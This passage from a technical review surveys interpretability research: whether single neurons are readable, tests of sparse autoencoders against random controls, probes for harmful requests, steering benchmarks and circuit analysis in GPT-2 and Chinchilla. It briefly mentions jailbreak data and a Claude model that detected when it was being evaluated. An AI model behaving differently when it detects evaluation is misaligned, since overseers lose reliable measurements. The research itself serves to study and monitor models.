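The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 10, 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% figure. It reports that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, though some are "genuinely polysemantic". Cammarata is one of the five authors, all from Goodfire.

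Their experiments with weak activations help show whether a neuron's strongest examples are a fair guide to it. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only some of its components, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations have so little effect, researchers can mostly ignore them. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could stay low despite a large effect on the rare inputs where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the danger.

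They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. A second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage and was right 95% of the time, but this was an easy test because the comparison passages were random text. A description of neuron 221 as a song neuron would probably have passed the same test on Quora questions. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that the simulation could in principle repair. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. As with feature visualizations, this shows that the descriptions capture something the neurons respond to, but it doesn't show that they capture what usually activates them.

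*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post from outside Goodfire, checked part of the claim by repeating the weak-activation test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The post also notes that Goodfire left one always-active component of its model untouched. With that component included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

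Nanda also worries that researchers may be able to explain part of what a neuron does without ever being sure that the explanation is complete. The evidence above makes that worry more concrete, though it doesn't show that the neurons are unreadable. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, and even if each were accurate, a dangerous plan might depend on how harmless-looking neurons combine.

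Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support Cammarata on a narrower point. Working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". This is good evidence that strong examples can make a neuron look less coherent than it is. But the finding covers only what a neuron adds at a single moment, so a neuron might still have different jobs at different times.

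The 90% claim still needs a test like the one in the BERT study. Annotators would judge a random sample of poles without knowing whether each set of examples came from a neuron, a random direction or random text. Other people would then use the names to predict activations, including moderate ones, in a different dataset and on passages that resemble the neuron's examples but should not activate it. If neurons clearly do better than random directions and the names still predict activations in the new dataset, Cammarata has discovered something that the field missed for years. If the advantage disappears, the 90% mostly measures how easily people and language models find themes. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their paper, and inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study of the 90% claim.

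The names may have some use for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Choosing neurons this way requires no labels, which could help when a developer has no examples of the behavior yet.

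## Sparse autoencoders against random controls and simpler methods

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believed that most single neurons respond to unrelated things. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable as they are, there is much less reason to use SAEs. But SAEs are still a good case for the comparison with XAI, because they were the field's favorite tool for at least a year and a half, and several teams then ran the tests on them that had been used on saliency maps.

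### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes superposition, and in particular that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activations. Let x be the list of n activations that a layer produces for one token. Then x is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, m is much larger than n, and almost all the amounts aⱼ are zero for any one token. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them. Its encoder calculates how much of each dictionary item is present, and its decoder adds the items back together:

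z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here dⱼ is the direction of one item, zⱼ is that item's activation, and W, b and c are also learned. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over millions of tokens. The left part is the reconstruction error. The right part charges for every item in use, at a price λ that the researcher sets.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. Both reconstructions are perfect, but with λ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favors d₃. That is correct if the model was representing one feature. If it was representing two, with strengths 3 and 4, the SAE has wrongly merged them, but the loss is the same in either case.

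Newer designs limit the number of active items directly. TopK keeps the k most active items for each token. BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more items than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each item, and Matryoshka arranges the dictionary in nested levels.

According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the pioneering papers of 2023 found features in small language models for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2. They claimed that the features had single, coherent meanings where neurons often did not, and that this would help people understand safety mechanisms and misalignment. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAEs himself, says many people saw the method as a step toward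 "enumerative safety", a more ambitious plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. A common one is automated interpretability, which OpenAI applied to neurons in 2023. A language model describes each neuron or SAE feature, and the score depends on how well the description predicts where that neuron or feature is active.

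Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this measure with the same control that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of those models with random weights. In one copy, the random weights kept the original average and spread of each weight matrix. Another copy kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and a third was the model before training. In a further version, a token got new random numbers every time it occurred, so there was nothing consistent to find.

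Heap and colleagues scored 100 random items from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the version with inconsistent tokens stayed near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. Among the smallest models, the trained network had an advantage. Heap and colleagues also note that Bricken and colleagues, who wrote one of the pioneering papers, ran a random control on a single-layer network in 2023. The trained and random networks had clearly different scores in that test, but the result didn't carry over to larger models.

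There is a plausible reason why a random network yields readable items. Text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and each token has its own direction at the input. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix of random weights R, the result is

Rx = a₁(Rf₁) + a₂(Rf₂) + … + aₘ(Rfₘ)

The pieces point in new directions but are present in the same amounts, so an SAE can still find them. Similarly, Guided Backpropagation recovered photographs from random networks because the structure came from the input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

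Guided Backpropagation produced the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything, but the SAE's items differed between random and trained networks. In random networks, they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, in early and late layers alike, whereas in trained networks the items in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, because an item that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe and predict, and so scores very well. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, but one can't tell from the average score alone whether they do.

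In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which averages mislead in another way. For illustration, suppose a layer has 2,304 activations and its dictionary has 32 times as many items. Suppose also that 2,304 of the items reconstruct nearly everything in a way nobody can read, and the other 71,424 each respond to one particular pair of words. About 97% of the items would then get excellent scores, even though the unreadable 3% did almost all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each item's score by how often the item is active.

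### A test with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. To match the data, they trained SAEs with 3,200 dictionary items, about 20 of them active at a time.

They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 if the SAE does no better than always guessing the average and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. They measured discovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the table, an SAE has found a feature if one of its directions has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that feature.

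| Design | Features found, all equally common | Features found, some common and most rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When features were equally common, BatchTopK's explained variance was about 0.67, which most researchers would have considered reasonably good, even though its dictionary was almost entirely wrong. TopK's success shows that the features could be found. When frequencies were unequal, all four designs reached 0.71 but found almost only the most common features. If real SAEs behave like this, they are most likely to miss rare features, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the dangers to be in unusual cases.

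Real networks may be easier or harder for SAEs than the artificial data. The artificial features occur independently, and Korznikov and colleagues think realistic correlations would only make the task harder. TopK again did best on a separate benchmark that includes correlations. But the artificial data was crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. The SAEs the team compared on a real model were less than half as dense, using 160 items in 2,304 dimensions. Even so, TopK had no clear advantage on real activations over versions of itself with random parts.

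### Freezing parts of the dictionary

The random versions work differently from those of Heap and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and handicapped the SAE, in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions dⱼ are random and never change. Training can adjust only when each item is active and how strongly.
- With a frozen encoder, random numbers fix what each item responds to. Training can adjust the item's threshold and the direction it adds.
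- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but only until their similarity to the starting point has fallen to 0.8.

They trained all these on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 items each, and compared them on standard measures. For interpretability, a language model used each item's description to predict which of 100 passages activate the item. Half of the passages do, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing tests whether the best single item can classify text, for example reviews as positive or negative. In causal editing, the experimenter replaces some of the item activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that people there speak French. The score averages these two kinds of success.

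In the headline results, the handicapped SAEs score 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But each figure is for whichever frozen version did best on that measure. The details for BatchTopK are less dramatic:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
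| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen version comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. The baseline for the causal editing scores is 0.5, because an edit that changed nothing would fail completely at moving Paris and succeed completely at preserving the rest. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder gains only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE. In the other two layers tested, one of them in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so it means little that the frozen versions came close.

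Across designs and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so it's an exaggeration to say the frozen versions match them. With only three training runs per version, the comparisons could also have missed some real differences. Still, the dictionary is the whole product of an SAE, and in about a third of these comparisons the researchers couldn't show that learning all of it was better than fixing part of it at random.

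### Why soft-frozen is a weaker control

The most striking results, those for interpretability and causal editing, come from the soft-frozen version. It is the least random of the three, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it seems to. If r is an item's random starting direction, the item can end up as

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction perpendicular to r, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training chooses v. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. By pointing v at the feature, training can raise this to about 0.6.

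Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, if every item must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, the chance that any item can reach a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the good scores must come from clever combinations of nearly random directions. The calculation rules out an item that points straight at the feature, but an item with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature could still carry a lot of information about it.

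Their own follow-up experiment suggests that the learned part matters, although they read the result as a sign that the measure is insensitive to learning. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the share of v from 0.6 to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. A decoder completely frozen at the same kind of random start scored 0.56, so a small learned change in direction was enough to gain most of the difference between a random dictionary and a trained one.

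A frozen decoder of either kind is the wrong control for the interpretability score, because the score depends on when an item is active, and the encoder, which determines that, was still trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the items scored above 0.7, whereas the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Trained SAEs therefore do pass a randomized control on interpretability when the encoder is randomized. Still, 30% of such a dictionary is about 22,000 items, so a paper could show many convincing examples even if the encoder had never been trained.

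Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They advise anyone with a new SAE design to train the frozen versions alongside it and look at the gap on each measure separately. This is good advice, and their own results are more informative when read one measure at a time.

### Detecting harmful requests

Even an SAE that misses the true features could be useful. Smith and colleagues tested this on a task that matters to companies, detecting harmful user requests. Their baseline was a linear probe, which can use all of a layer's activations.

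They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar inputs. A probe that uses thousands of activations may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. They thought a probe restricted to a few interpretable SAE features would be more likely to detect the concept itself.

To find out, they ran Gemma 2 9B on harmful and ordinary requests. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They turned some harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 came from different collections and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that weren't in the training set.

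They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE item could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 items did well on the training set and on new examples of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

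Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activations x, and its AUC on unfamiliar examples fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The reconstruction had lost information relevant to harmful intent. This loss can't be the whole problem, and they suggest other possible causes. The model may not build harmful intent out of a few simple concepts, the SAE may have missed the right ones, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. They couldn't determine which of these was responsible.

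The linear probe did so well that the SAE could at best have matched it. But the SAE helped prepare the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which improved the data for the linear probe too. They aren't sure they would have noticed the differences without the SAE.

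### A fair place in the toolkit

A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested four situations in which readable items might help: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data.

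The researchers imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five standard methods, including a simple linear probe like DeepMind's. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, which is separate from the test data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the quiver and checked whether the practitioner's test scores improved. This is fairer than comparing many SAEs with one rival and reporting the best SAE, which might just have been lucky on the test data.

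With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. With few examples or classes of unequal size, the practitioner picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average again didn't improve. Choosing a probe by its validation score doesn't work when the validation data is itself unreliable, so the tests with wrong labels and shifted data compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. The SAE probe didn't do better in either case.

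One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with shifted test data in other languages. The eight items that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms, but also an unrelated one for materials in scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the items by their descriptions and the researchers kept only the most relevant, performance on the shifted data improved slightly, so the readable descriptions were of some use.

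Kantamneni and colleagues also tested uses of SAEs that don't depend on classification scores, such as finding accidental patterns or bad labels in a dataset. SAEs worked, but so did simpler methods, such as looking at the texts in a large general collection that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. This result weakens DeepMind's one positive finding, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

These two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But they also helped create Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that both studies tested, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

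### Steering, and a problem for some skeptics

Researchers can also use SAEs to change what a model does. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, adding its direction to the activations should make the model talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Potts and colleagues, 2025) tests how well methods steer models in this way and how well they detect concepts in text.

AxBench took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models and used a language model to write examples with and without each concept. To test steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0.

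Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further. SAEs weren't competitive at steering or at detection. They even did worse than the difference in means, which is about as simple as a method can be:

w = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

One steers the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations and detects the concept by checking how far a text's activations point along w. This method and others that work on activations did best at detection.

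There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The competing methods learned from labeled examples of each concept, while the SAEs learned from unlabeled text. The concepts also came from automatic descriptions of the SAE features, so every concept was guaranteed a matching feature, but a wrong description lowered the SAE's score even though the feature's direction may have been good.

AxBench also counts against representation engineering, the alternative that skeptics like Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, at least for steering. The benchmark included one of its techniques, linear artificial tomography, which looks for the direction along which pairs of activations differ most. Like everything else, it lost to prompting at steering. A new method by Wu and colleagues, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering, came close to prompting and finetuning. The success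 of the difference in means at detection also suggests that these models contain useful directions and that the difficulty is finding them without labels.

### What defenders say

One reply is that the critics tested SAEs on the wrong task. A linear probe needs someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, while an SAE lists candidate concepts that nobody had thought of. Peng and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts. The DeepMind team largely agrees that the best applications are in discovery, and the item for question marks is a small example. But a known baseline can find the same thing with fewer resources, as it did with the accidental patterns. Audits, in which researchers search a model for a flaw that others have planted, test the claim about discovery more directly.

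Marks doubts that probing experiments show much about SAEs. He argues that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. He counts an ordinary probe used only as a classifier as a method from outside interpretability. When such a probe does better, he takes the result as evidence that interpretability as a whole, rather than SAEs in particular, is less necessary than people thought.

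Marks also puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in correcting a known problem without data that isolates it. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender and used SAE items to remove gender's influence, without any examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought, but he maintains that there are harder versions with no such shortcut. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

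Another commenter on DeepMind's post asked whether the experiment tested for the human concept of harmful intent or the model's. The labels reflect the human concept, and a linear probe is trained to find it. The model's concept may be slightly different, in which case a good SAE should find the model's version and score lower as a result. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether SAEs explain the model, though it wouldn't help a company that needs a filter for harmful requests.

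Defenders of SAEs have made progress on steering. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that choosing features better improves the results, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report SAEs that come close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, on AxBench. They conclude that the benchmark had understated how well SAEs can steer. This supports the suspicion that bad labels were part of the problem. But their best results depend on selecting and labeling features with supervision, and an SAE's main advantage over the difference in means was supposed to be that it doesn't need labeled data. They also describe their work as a partial rebuttal. More encouragingly, when they used only the parts of their procedure that concern interpretability, the features they selected still had surprisingly strong effects in line with their labels.

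*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post to the 113-dataset study, allows that some future form of SAE may prove useful, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones are great. Smith and colleagues add that it is very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, so nobody can confidently predict which flaws future SAEs will still have. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but it doesn't justify relying on SAEs today. It also needs some limit, since one could make the same argument for any method that keeps underperforming.

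### DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They said their results on harmful requests were disheartening but wouldn't have justified the decision on their own. They also considered other teams' failures with probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something), and the shortage of clear successes. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat baselines. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs but planned to keep using them as one tool among several.

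The change had broadened by late 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a shift away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now tries to choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It still welcomes exploratory research, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate the results. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only when those fail.

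In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being evaluated. Simple steering worked better there than complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

This is evidence against the view that mechanistic interpretability has merely repeated XAI's habits. Comparable tests took four years for Guided Backpropagation and about a decade for feature visualization. An early SAE paper included a random control, and tough comparisons with baselines appeared within about two years, some of them from people who had built the tools. But the comparisons came after heavy investment, and their results were mostly what a skeptic would have predicted. The team's new standard is also close to what critics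 of XAI had been asking for. Amodei's hope for a nearly complete diagnostic instrument depends more on the ambitious program that DeepMind has moved away from.

Much of the 2026 research on SAEs was about how to judge them. It includes the frozen controls, the new results on steering, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which questions the tests themselves. In a reply to Marks, the DeepMind team suggests a modest role for SAEs, as an unsupervised method for grouping activations rather than a way to uncover the model's true units. Marks agrees and says he had always used them that way. On this view, an SAE feature is a hypothesis about what the model might be doing, which researchers still have to test by other means.

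## Circuits and what causal interventions can prove

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability think their field differs from XAI mainly because its researchers intervene inside the network. Researchers use these interventions mostly to find and check circuits.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit (the model's score before it is converted into a probability) from the right name's. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference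 of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small do roughly this. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It assigns each position a weight, "attends" most to those with the largest weights, and adds information from them to the model's running state. The model's heads are spread across 12 layers.

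To ablate one head, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the difference between the two names' scores.
2. Fill the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and average the head's output over many such sentences.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the head's output with that average.
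4. See how far the difference falls.

The average keeps what the head contributes to any sentence of this form and removes whatever depends on the repeated name. Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but it gave noisy results, and zero is an arbitrary value that later parts of the model may not normally receive.

Ablation measures a head's total effect, including effects that pass through other heads. For direct effects, the team developed a form of activation patching that they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and copied in the head's output from the three-name sentence, but only along the direct path to one chosen destination. They started with the final scores and found the heads that affected them directly. Then they looked for the heads that affected those, and so worked backward through the network. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

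| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | Signal at the second "John" where the first one is |
| Induction | Send a similar signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
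| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

A saliency map of this sentence would presumably mark "Mary" and both occurrences of "John", which fits more than one algorithm. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues made sentences that varied the name and the position separately, and patched in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads. When the positions differed, performance fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When only the names differed, the effect was less than 8% as large. So the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on which position to avoid. A saliency map could not have shown this, because both algorithms depend on the same words.

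### How much of the behavior the circuit explains

Let F(M) be the average score difference for the whole model, and F(C) the same for the circuit when everything outside it is ablated. (As elsewhere in the study, this concerns attention heads only. The blocks of ordinary neurons between them stayed in place.) Wang and colleagues used three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
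- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every group K of heads in the circuit, so that circuit and model still match after the same damage.
- Minimality: for every head v there should be some group K such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that the circuit has no idle parts.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the model's score. Completeness looked good when the team removed random groups or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging groups, the completeness gap reached as much as 3.09, nearly the model's full score.

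They also compared the circuit with a simple baseline, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. The baseline's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would look better on faithfulness alone, even though it leaves out parts known to matter. It did worse than the full circuit when the team removed random groups, but both circuits failed about equally badly when the team searched for damaging groups.

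Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all the ones they had identified at once. Performance fell by only 5%, and eight other heads were now copying the name. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that the ablated part was doing nothing. The team suspects that the backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them.

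The circuit did yield a prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another "John" instead made it slightly more accurate, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't explain.

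Stephen Casper found a different kind of gap in 2023. In his example, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone, and the model has to name the recipient. The three-step procedure outputs "Alice", because Bob and Charlie both occur twice. Casper reports that GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie", so the model must have some other way to find indirect objects. This doesn't refute the circuit, because Wang and colleagues made their claims about their own templates. But 15 templates don't justify a name as broad as "indirect object identification", just as tests on Quora questions didn't justify the name "song neuron".

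### The same methods in a model 600 times larger

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, compared with 117 million in GPT-2 small. They chose multiple-choice questions because answering them takes a skill that smaller models lacked. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla did somewhat better than chance when scored on the text of its answers, but not when it had to give the letter. The researchers didn't try to explain how Chinchilla finds the right answer, only how it gets from that answer to the right letter.

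They found 45 components, out of about 5,200, that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. To test these components, they ran the model on a question whose answer was, say, B, but replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a question whose answer was D. Chinchilla then mostly answered D. This method of finding components evidently works in a large model.

It was harder to say what the components do. The most interesting ones, which they call correct letter heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, the query, with a list from each earlier position, the key. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of these lists were enough to preserve the heads' performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode something like "Nth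 item in a list", and tested this by changing the questions:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Other separators between the answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D | The three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance |
| Numbers in place of letters | Chinchilla did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

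Hendrycks and Hiscott list this study as a failure because of such changes in format, but its detailed results are more favorable. Changes of format in the narrow sense did no harm, and the heads still responded partly to unfamiliar letters. The response may have been incomplete because Chinchilla had seen few lists labeled X, P, B and G. The researchers wrote a short program to describe the heads but warned that its variable names are right only to a first approximation, and that it might fail on mixed labels such as 1, 2, C and D. It would be hard to tell from a saliency map so precisely where an explanation stops working.

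Still, the study supports the worry that short explanations leave out exceptions. Months of work produced only a partial account of the last few steps a 70-billion-parameter model takes to copy a letter, even though copying should be among the easier behaviors to explain. It also remained puzzling that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers suspect that backup behavior distorted some of their other results.

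### When either of two causes is enough

Backup heads are an example of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Suppose two components, A and B, each add 1.0 to the score for the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the score is at least 0.5.

| Components left in | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | Right |
| A only | 1.0 | Right |
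| B only | 1.0 | Right |
| Neither | 0 | Wrong |

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and either one alone is enough to produce the correct answer. A researcher who removes one at a time sees no change in the answer and concludes that neither matters. A second researcher keeps only A, finds that the model still answers correctly, and publishes A as the circuit, while a third does the same with B. Both circuits reproduce the answer and contain no unnecessary parts, but each leaves out half of what the model does.

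Measuring the score instead of the answer would reveal the problem here, because removing either component lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.0. But it would miss B if B were a backup that added its 1.0 only when A was missing, since the score would be 1.0 with or without A. The completeness test would detect B even then, because with A removed, a circuit consisting only of A scores 0, while the model still scores 1.0.

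*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a similar case, in which the output is on if either of two components, A or B, is on. It shows that a preference for simple explanations can't decide between the two small circuits, one with only A and one with only B, because they are equally simple. A different intervention can rule out both. When both components are off, switching on A alone turns on the output, which refutes the B-only account because it predicts no change. Switching on B alone refutes the A-only account in the same way. Where some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can only shorten the list of explanations that do. Researchers could choose the decisive intervention in this example because they already knew the mechanism, which they don't in a large network.

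### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how bad the problem can get, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A person could compute this as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

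They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for parts that could implement each one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

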